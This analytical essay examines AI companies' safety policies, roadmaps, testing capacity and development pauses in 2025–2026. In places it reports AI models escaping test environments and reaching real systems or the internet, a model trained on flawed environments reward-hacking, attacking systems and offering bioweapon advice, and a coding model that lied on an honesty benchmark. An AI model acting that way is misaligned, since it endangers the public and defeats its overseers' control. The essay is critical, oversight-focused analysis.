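In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its overall level of protection at least matches theirs.

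A third provision applies if a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if Anthropic and two competitors are months apart and one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. This looks like the most realistic of the possible situations, and the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest in it. A model that is dangerous only because it helps with biological weapons might not be "highly capable" in the policy's sense, in which case the promises wouldn't cover it either. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the AI-research threshold, so the appendix now applies to real models.

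Anthropic replaced the old rule with two kinds of document. One is a risk report, which it must publish every three to six months, covering its public models and some used only internally. For each threat, it must estimate the risk that remains despite its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If it defends a decision by pointing to its rivals, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements are demanding, and the old policy had nothing quite like them.

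Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, addresses misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, through a chain of claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes a review by Claude. Readers can challenge a specific claim, which they couldn't do with a bare statement that a model was below a threshold. But Anthropic hasn't promised to stop if a critic refutes one of the claims.

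### One goal from target to result

The second new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it couldn't achieve it. Readers can check by comparing the current goals with Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which keeps the old wording of each one.

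One goal was to launch "moonshot" security projects that would explore unusual ways to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers. The February target was to launch them by 1 April. One candidate was a small working research lab under extreme security, with isolated networks and equally strict physical protection, to find out how much these measures would slow people down.

On 2 April, Anthropic declared the goal complete because it had chosen two projects and started on them. It then set a new target for each. By 15 May, it would finish the first phase of the secure lab project, which was to list the parts it would need and make a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. By 30 September, it would build a prototype for the other project, a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of model weights. This would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered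 a model.

Ten days before the May deadline, the company moved it to 30 September. It wanted the same people to work on a broader effort to fix many ordinary security weaknesses, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" both. For the first project, it had the inventory and had gone beyond the first phase by building test environments and running real work in them. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that Anthropic's scepticism in May was too strong. But it had not focused on the physical security controls. The second project produced a working prototype, and during it Anthropic began signing all model output that passes through its internal systems. The signatures had already revealed one rare, harmless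 error.

The lab project finished four and a half months after its first deadline, with one planned part largely undone and another further along than promised. That seems a respectable result for research. But Anthropic had a lot of discretion in judging its own work. It called the goal "broadly achieved" after redefining it twice, and nobody outside the company has seen the prototypes.

The other archived goals vary a lot. For one, Anthropic had to build an automated system that found more jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programme. Anthropic could have failed this goal in a way that everyone would have recognised, but it finished almost three months early. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, usually in a day or two, while the humans had taken weeks or months.

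The outcome was less clear for a goal about keeping Claude's training consistent with its published constitution. Anthropic retired the goal in October, reporting that it had tested its arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on training data because it had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. For a goal on data retention, the company wrote the internal report it had promised, then decided against setting the follow-up goal, as it had allowed for from the start.

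Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), as it stood in May, described AI that could fully automate the work of top research teams as plausible by early 2027. The target date for the broad security effort, on which much else depends, was July 2027. Anthropic was trying to speed up that effort, but on the written schedule the protection could have arrived months after the AI it was needed for.

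EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October update added a goal to publish a framework on the speed of AI development. Anthropic now thinks that rules about how fast research proceeds may need to accompany rules about releasing dangerous models. Depending on what it contains, the framework could come closest to replacing the pause clause.

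### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 added a statement that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix on competitors didn't require it. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. That is true, so the statement adds little to the policy.

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers. This tightened the policy, because a full outside review is otherwise required only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that an outside researcher would need.

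Version 3.3 widened the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in one way and narrowed it in another. Before, the weapon had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the model had to "significantly help" a team make and use it. Now damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, so the threshold covers more weapons. But the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, which demands more than significant help. A given model could therefore cross the new threshold earlier or later than it would have crossed the old one.

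Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public risk report. It also requires Anthropic to give the full text to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before. Anthropic says it made this change because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so 200 is under 4% of the staff. The rest get a version with minimal redactions, but fewer people are now able to notice if the public version leaves out something important.

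The same version also changed the AI-research threshold, which Version 3.1 had already revised. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. It won't treat it as crossed if AI tools speed up research but overall progress stays steady because other things have slowed down. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

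### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February rewrite: its thresholds were ambiguous, politics had shifted against regulation, and no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it would need.

There is good evidence that the risks were ambiguous. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were unclear, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. The company had similar trouble assessing its models' ability to do AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold in that area, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more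 subjective.

It is much less clear that ambiguity is a reason to remove a pause clause. A company can deal with an unclear threshold by treating it as crossed whenever it can't show otherwise, as Anthropic did in May 2025. This is practical when the safeguard is a filter, but a long halt based on weak evidence would be very expensive, so ambiguity does make a pause clause harder to comply with. Anthropic's own complaint was narrower. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but unclear results persuaded nobody. That is a reason to stop using thresholds to build consensus. The new policy still depends on thresholds, and Anthropic has since had to rewrite two of them.

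Anthropic's political reason for dropping the clause was fair at the time, at least for the US federal government. Other governments had a better record, and Anthropic cited new laws in California, New York and the European Union as evidence that its policy had been influential. The federal climate seems to have shifted since. By November, Amodei was pointing to a White House accord in favor of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. If hostile politics justified dropping the clause, an improvement ought to be a reason to restore some of it. Version 3.4 doesn't provide for that, except in the appendix on competitors.

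Anthropic's example of a safeguard that no company can provide alone was RAND's level 5, which means security against the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this impossible at present without help from national security agencies. But in the same rewrite, Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for the industry, even for its most advanced threshold. The example therefore doesn't show that Anthropic needed level 5. Level 4 may also be too hard for one company, but Anthropic didn't argue that.

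A more basic difficulty is that the pause clause existed for the case where safeguards weren't available. It required a company not to build a model it couldn't secure, so the impossibility of a safeguard can't by itself justify dropping the clause. Anthropic needs a further argument, and it does argue that pausing while others continue could leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

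That claim could be true, depending on whether Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would take its place and how much influence it would lose by falling behind. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Even if the claim is true, the old policy's footnote about rivals already addressed it. Anthropic could have kept the clause and used the exception when it needed to. Pausing was the default under the old text, and Anthropic would have had to justify any exception publicly when it made one. Now it continues building unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, much of which only those competitors have. The requirement to explain the risks and benefits in each report restores some of the burden of justification, but it doesn't make pausing the default again.

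### The critics

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the rewrite leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, but decides for itself whether the argument is good. Mowshowitz sympathises with a company that doesn't know where all of its red lines are, but thinks it's a bad sign if the company can't name any.

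This criticism is slightly too harsh. Anthropic did commit to keeping its biological safeguards at least as strong as they were, and releasing a similar model with weaker filters would plainly break that promise. But the criticism seems right about future dangers, which worry Mowshowitz most. Elsewhere in the post, Mowshowitz picks out the softer commitments that matter most: regular risk reports, the Roadmap, and the points at which senior executives, the board and the Trust can block a big advance in capability. These are all procedures that require people to think and to sign their names, and their effect depends on who those people are.

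Other critics focused more on what Anthropic had led people to believe. On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one critic objected that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. The reply is that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Both points can be true. Nobody can easily check what employees said in conversation, but most readers of the policy would have thought it was binding, because its opening lines described a public commitment not to train or deploy certain models, while the exception that depended on rivals' behavior was in a footnote.

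People may have taken jobs at Anthropic or defended it to sceptics because of that impression, and they can't undo those choices now. This is the time-inconsistency problem again, and it can arise even if Anthropic acted in good faith.

GovAI points out that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The 2023 policy may therefore have had some of its most lasting effects outside the company. Anthropic can't amend those laws the way it amended its policy. But lawmakers borrowed the idea that companies should publish a framework for managing severe risks, which is easier to legislate than a duty to pause.

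Anthropic was still willing to wait after it removed the clause in February. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But removing the clause ended the company's obligation to stop, so outsiders could no longer say in advance when it would have to.

### How to judge a revision

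Companies will keep revising these documents, and they should, because a framework from 2023 would be nearly useless today. An observer can learn a lot about a revision by checking whether the company announced it before the old rule would have applied, what the company gave up by making it, what replaced the old rule, and whether it is possible for the company to break the new one.

Version 3.0 narrowly passes on timing. Anthropic hadn't declared that any model required a pause, but it had just reported that one of its thresholds was getting harder to rule out. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it took effect, which is too late to look like a decision made on principle. OpenAI's clause on rivals does better because the company announced in advance under what circumstances it would relax its rules. Anthropic could make its timing less suspicious by giving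 notice of changes. At present, it only has to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect.

How much a policy change burdens a company is evidence of why the company made it. Version 3.0 freed Anthropic from a potentially enormous expense and added much smaller burdens, mainly writing reports and the embarrassment of missing goals. It is therefore poor evidence of the company's commitment to safety, although a change that saves money can still be correct. Version 3.2 is better evidence because it gave the trustees the power to order a review, and managers gain nothing obvious from giving that power to someone else.

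Anthropic also changed the kind of promise it made, from restraint to disclosure. In the earlier inequality, more disclosure raises the chance that outsiders notice a danger. But a company that openly reports a high risk and carries on may now be keeping its promises, which would leave outsiders no broken promise to punish.

Finally, some of the replacement commitments are specific enough that a failure would be easy to recognize. If seven months go by without a risk report, Anthropic has broken its policy. A dated goal with a numerical comparison, like the one on jailbreaks, also leaves little room for argument. "A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" is harder to check, because Anthropic both writes the argument and judges it. One remedy, suggested in Anthropic's own policy, is for third parties to determine which arguments are adequate. If Anthropic named such a body now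 and agreed to delay a release when that body rejected its argument, outsiders could see whether it kept the commitment.

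## Keeping safety work in step with growth

A company can keep every line of its safety framework and still become less careful if the people who apply it have more to check each year but no more time. Their workload depends on how many models the company releases, how much each one can do, how much code and how many experiments go into building them, and how many outside firms handle them. Revenue is only a rough guide to these, and the speed of research is probably a better one. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A safety team that was only just keeping up in 2025 would have needed to do about twice as much work by then.

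### Testing time

A company can truthfully say that it has doubled its testing staff while spending less testing time on each model. Suppose it has 10 testers who each work 48 weeks a year, and it releases 4 models that year. Each model gets 120 tester-weeks. If it doubles its testers to 20 and triples its releases to 12 the next year, each model gets 80 tester-weeks, a third less.

The new models will probably also have more abilities to test. If each needs 150 tests instead of 100, the time for each test falls by more than half, and the company would need 45 testers to restore it. Automation that let each tester do 50% more work would make up for the extra releases, but not for the extra tests.

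Hiring more testers doesn't speed up every test. A six-week volunteer trial takes six weeks however many testers the company has, so the time the company leaves between finishing a model and releasing it also matters.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given testers just days to assess its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for the new o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the shorter testing "reckless", and that some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could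 help with biological weapons.

All three accounts rely on the same newspaper report and its unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. The six months spent testing GPT-4 is also a high baseline, since OpenAI probably had to invent many of those tests and could reuse them for o3. But a few days isn't long enough for a laboratory trial, or for testers to follow up a surprising result.

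Much less is public about testing times in 2026. OpenAI describes giving outside testers early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before it is finished. This lets testing begin sooner, so counting only the days just before release understates the total testing time. But the model they test may differ from the one the public gets.

Some tests can be run in less time without becoming worse. For example, the automated jailbreak-finder described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* usually took only a day or two to match the best human entries.

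Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Amodei wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Unlike a target for the number of testers, a fixed wait would guarantee testers some time with a model before the company relies on it internally, but 14 days is too short for many of the slower tests.

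### System cards that came late or not at all

When companies release models quickly, they can fall behind on safety documentation too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

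When a card is late, people use the model before outsiders can read the test results, and any criticism comes too late to affect the release. The company may still have tested on time. The companies' explanations are also a problem, because if "experimental" or non-"frontier" models don't need a card, a company can avoid publishing one by changing the model's label.

Gallagher describes a similar case at Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for new risk evaluations,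 a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google hasn't confirmed this. But the jump in the score seems large enough to require new evaluations under Google's own rule, whichever model Deep Think was using. Google says it ran new evaluations, and it could have settled the question by publishing them.

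In other recent cases, the company reported its results and the dispute was about what they meant. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cyberattacks. On page 29 of the model's safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the missing safeguards were required only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the wording clear.

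xAI had a simpler rule and broke it more plainly. In August 2025, a week after promising not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI's defence was that the rule didn't apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. That seems right, and in any case xAI could have written the exception into the rule a week earlier.

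### Computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with the teams that train models and serve customers. OpenAI made the most specific promise of computing power for safety research. In July 2023, it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date to this effort over the next four years.

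*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), based on interviews with about six people familiar with the team's work, reports that the team never came close to receiving that share. It received an ordinary share of the budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish research, including an experiment that used a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 both of its leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, reassigning about 25 people. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

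It is hard to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by then. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, 1% to 2% in the first year was on schedule. Disbanding the team made it much less likely that OpenAI would provide the rest. But OpenAI had promised the computing power to the effort rather than the team, so it could have argued that safety research elsewhere in the company counted.

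Even if OpenAI had kept this promise in full, its safety research would not have kept pace with its growth, because the 20% applied only to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and the team got its 20 units evenly over four years, or 5 a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use each year, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth.

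Most of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted as a board member to fire Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. But another said the team had been short of chips from the start. On either account, the team needed a powerful advocate to get chips, which it wouldn't have needed with a firm allocation.

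No developer seems to publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticized Anthropic, among other complaints, for heavy internal spending on computing to speed up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his criticism and Amodei's reply. Amodei considers the spending ordinary business and points out that it came before his call for a slowdown. He also lists sacrifices he says Anthropic has made for safety, such as very strict biological filters. These may well be real, but they don't show how Anthropic divides its computing power.

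### Reviewing what AI has written

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, up from 80% in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* for the June figure. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The September and third-quarter figures come from Anthropic's amended filing, as reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) also gives a figure of about 90%, from Anthropic's filings before its listing.

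Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and a colleague could carefully read 300 lines an hour, so reviewing a day's work took 20 minutes. At 45 times the volume, the review takes 15 hours. The extra code doesn't represent 45 times as much progress, and Anthropic itself warned in June that lines of code overstate productivity. But a reviewer still has to review every line, including the ones that achieve little.

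People can't read everything closely, so the company has to decide what they will read and what to leave to software. Anthropic runs automated checks on changes to its infrastructure code before accepting them. According to tokenfeed, a small news site, the company estimated in June that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that had got past human reviewers. That is a useful second check, but most of those problems would still have got through. A model may also overlook the same mistakes when it reviews code as when it writes it. Human reviewers are therefore probably most valuable where an error would be serious and Claude's judgement is least independent, such as in the code that monitors Claude.

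Claude has also begun to direct research. Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Anthropic estimates Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and people still supervised the work, but such a steep rise is probably real.

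People who supervise Claude's research have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and whether Claude's interpretation of the result is correct. This is getting harder. In an internal Anthropic test, Claude's choice of the next step at difficult moments in a research project matched a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web. As Claude improves, supervisors who overrule it will more often be wrong, and they will learn to defer. That habit would be dangerous if Claude's rare errors were serious or deliberate. In Anthropic's (2025) survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, some already worried about becoming less able to supervise Claude's output.

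The best-documented failure of review capacity happened in training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on many tasks, and the training process rewards good results. Each task has its own environment, for example a copy of a faulty program and an automatic check on whether the model has fixed it. If the check is poor, the model can learn to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

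Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to review each flag, and faults accumulated. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

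Anthropic had to slow the supply of new environments until the reviewers caught up, and it has since tightened the rules for dismissing a flag. More automated monitoring alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because it would have sent more flags to the same reviewers.

Anthropic then ran an experiment to test how much such faults can matter. It trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, and it was willing to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Training on 80 environments with known faults is much more extreme than training on a few that slip through, so the result doesn't measure how much harm the missed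 flags did, but it suggests that a month's freeze is worth the delay.

### Supervising outside testers

Outside firms that measure a model's hacking ability usually need a version with some safeguards switched off, because otherwise they would be measuring the safeguards. Each additional firm is another place where a mistake could let a dangerous model loose. Anthropic admits that its big effort in the spring to improve security overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly ran automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. In July, it disclosed that Claude had reached real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm.

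Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain rules. The test environment should normally have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before each evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision. The tester should confirm that the task is possible, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, but should not assure it that there is no connection, since that might be false. A monitor should end the run if the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

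An inspector could check compliance with most of these rules, but so far the partner firms only have to promise to follow them. Anthropic has to check whether they do, and that work grows with each new partner. OpenAI has to do the same, since it also gives some outside testers models with fewer safeguards.

Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Anthropic is replacing third-party software components with its own code to make its models harder to steal. This should reduce how much it has to supervise suppliers and rely on their security, while giving its own staff more code to review.

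### Staff

Anthropic has repeatedly moved people from other work to fill these gaps. In the spring of 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, shifted some researchers from training models to safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In July, the company was hiring 32 specialists to prevent misuse in areas such as nuclear weapons, explosives and fraud, according to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026).

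The transfers Amodei announced in November went further. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. Nolan reports that it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Moving a model-builder to safety shifts the balance toward safety more than hiring a safety researcher does, because it also slows the work that safety has to keep up with. It probably also requires a bigger sacrifice from the company, which makes it better evidence of sincerity. But Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so some of the people it moved may have had less to do in their old jobs. The transfers will be stronger evidence if they outlast the delay. Experts in making training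 efficient aren't necessarily experts in alignment, but the people who built faulty training environments may be the best ones to fix them.

It's hard to judge the size of the effort without knowing how many people were already doing this work. A hundred employees are about 2% of Anthropic's staff in September. Adding 100 people would be a big change if 300 had been working on safety, but a much smaller one if 1,000 had.

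Numbers may also fail to show a change in attitudes. Anthropic's early employees came mostly from the AI safety community, and three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of systems that "put safety and humans at the center". Five unnamed people can't represent a staff of more than 5,000, and people who leave may be unhappier than those who stay. Still, their account is plausible for a company where most of the staff arrived within the past two years, because new recruits learn what matters partly from colleagues, many of whom are also new.

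OpenAI has lost or dispersed several groups of safety staff. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left after the superalignment team's leaders resigned, including John Schulman, a cofounder of the company. OpenAI later broke up its mission alignment team and spread the members across the company, according to foxxelabs' *Major AI Safety Upheaval*, a post on a small website. This can bring safety staff closer to the products they are supposed to make safe, but it also makes them harder to count. When The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," Tech Brew reports. One representative's confused answer is weak evidence about how many such researchers OpenAI employs, but the company could easily correct the impression by publishing the number.

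In August 2024, Google DeepMind's main team for the risks of highly advanced AI reported that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. Those are fast rates for a research team, but the figures are more than two years old and don't include a headcount.

### What companies could publish

Most of what an observer would want to know is a simple ratio or a date, and the companies must already have much of it. They publish some parts:

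| Subject | What companies publish | What would show whether safety is keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Anthropic has announced several transfers | The number of safety and security staff each quarter, as a share of all technical staff |
| Computing power | OpenAI made a pledge in 2023 | The share that safety research actually used |
| Testing time | System cards list the tests | Tester-weeks for each release, and days between the final version and release |
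| Documents | Most major models get a system card | The date of the card beside the date of first public use, for updates and previews too |
| Review | Anthropic gives the share of code Claude wrote and of research it led | The share of changes that a person read, and the number of serious faults found later |
| Outside testers | Anthropic has published its rules for them | How many testers Anthropic inspected, and how many broke a rule |

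Companies have some fair reasons to withhold information. Exact figures for computing power could help a rival, and a list of code that nobody reads could help an attacker. Companies could avoid most of this risk by publishing percentages a few months late. These reasons don't apply to the dates of system cards, which are already public.

Agreeing on what counts as safety work would be harder. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a security engineer protects trade secrets as well as the public. A company could double its reported safety staff by reclassifying people, so tracking one company over time under a fixed definition would be more informative than comparing companies. An auditor should confirm that the definition hasn't changed.

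Campbell reports that Anthropic has already published three measures of how fast its AI development is moving, along with the 26% figure. If it also reported the staff, computing power and review it devotes to safety on the same schedule, readers could see whether these were growing as fast as the research.

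## Holding back a model or a training run

A company whose safety work has fallen behind its models can speed up the safety work or slow down the models. Slowing down usually costs the company more, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI did it more than once. News outlets ran headlines calling nearly all of these decisions pauses, although what stopped ranged from the sale of a finished product to a training run that hadn't begun.

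### Where a company can stop

Developers build and release a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model picks up most of its general knowledge by learning to predict an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks. Staff start using the model inside the company, often to help build its successor, before the company releases it to customers.

Delaying the release keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but someone could still steal the weights, or the model could do damage while staff are testing it. Halting reinforcement learning stops a model from becoming more capable and from acting in its training environments. Delaying pretraining is the earliest option, and it prevents both theft and loss of control because there is no model yet. It may also be the least painful option, because the company isn't left with a finished product it can't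 sell.

For each decision, an observer wants to know what triggered it, who made it, what exactly stopped, what evidence would allow the work to restart, and what rivals did in the meantime.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its biological threshold | Nothing that outsiders could see | No announced delay |
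| Anthropic, February 2026 | The hacking ability of its Mythos models | General release | About four months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | An escape from a test in July, and signs that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Two incidents reported in late July | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
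| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model in training reached the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | A decision to require better security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

In every case the company itself decided. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to the company's leaders.

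### Two releases at Anthropic

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and released the model the same day. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic didn't need to pause because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready in time. A company that prepares its safeguards early enough can avoid a pause, so the absence of a delay isn't a sign of carelessness.

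Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but held them back from wide release because it judged them too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April it gave selected organisations a preview so they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools. It made the models generally available in June, after working on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses.

No rule required this, because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its rivals weren't waiting, since OpenAI had released a coding model that same February that it rated "High" for cyberattacks. Four months is a long time to keep a leading product from most customers, so this is probably the best evidence of restraint among the six cases. But Anthropic could use the models itself throughout, and a company short of chips might have limited access anyway because very large models are expensive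 to run.

### OpenAI in August 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find flaws that a program's makers don't know about and build working attacks on many well-defended systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets, given only a general goal.

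The framework requires safeguards during development at this level, so OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter controls. Constantin suggests this may be the first time a leading developer slowed down because of what its own model could do. Anthropic had earlier delayed the release of Mythos, but OpenAI was restricting work inside the company.

Eleven days later, the company announced broader measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the July incident, in which its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI first cut off models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning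 for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other work were still on hold, but smaller training runs continued. Altman also said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause "narrower than the word implies", which is fair.

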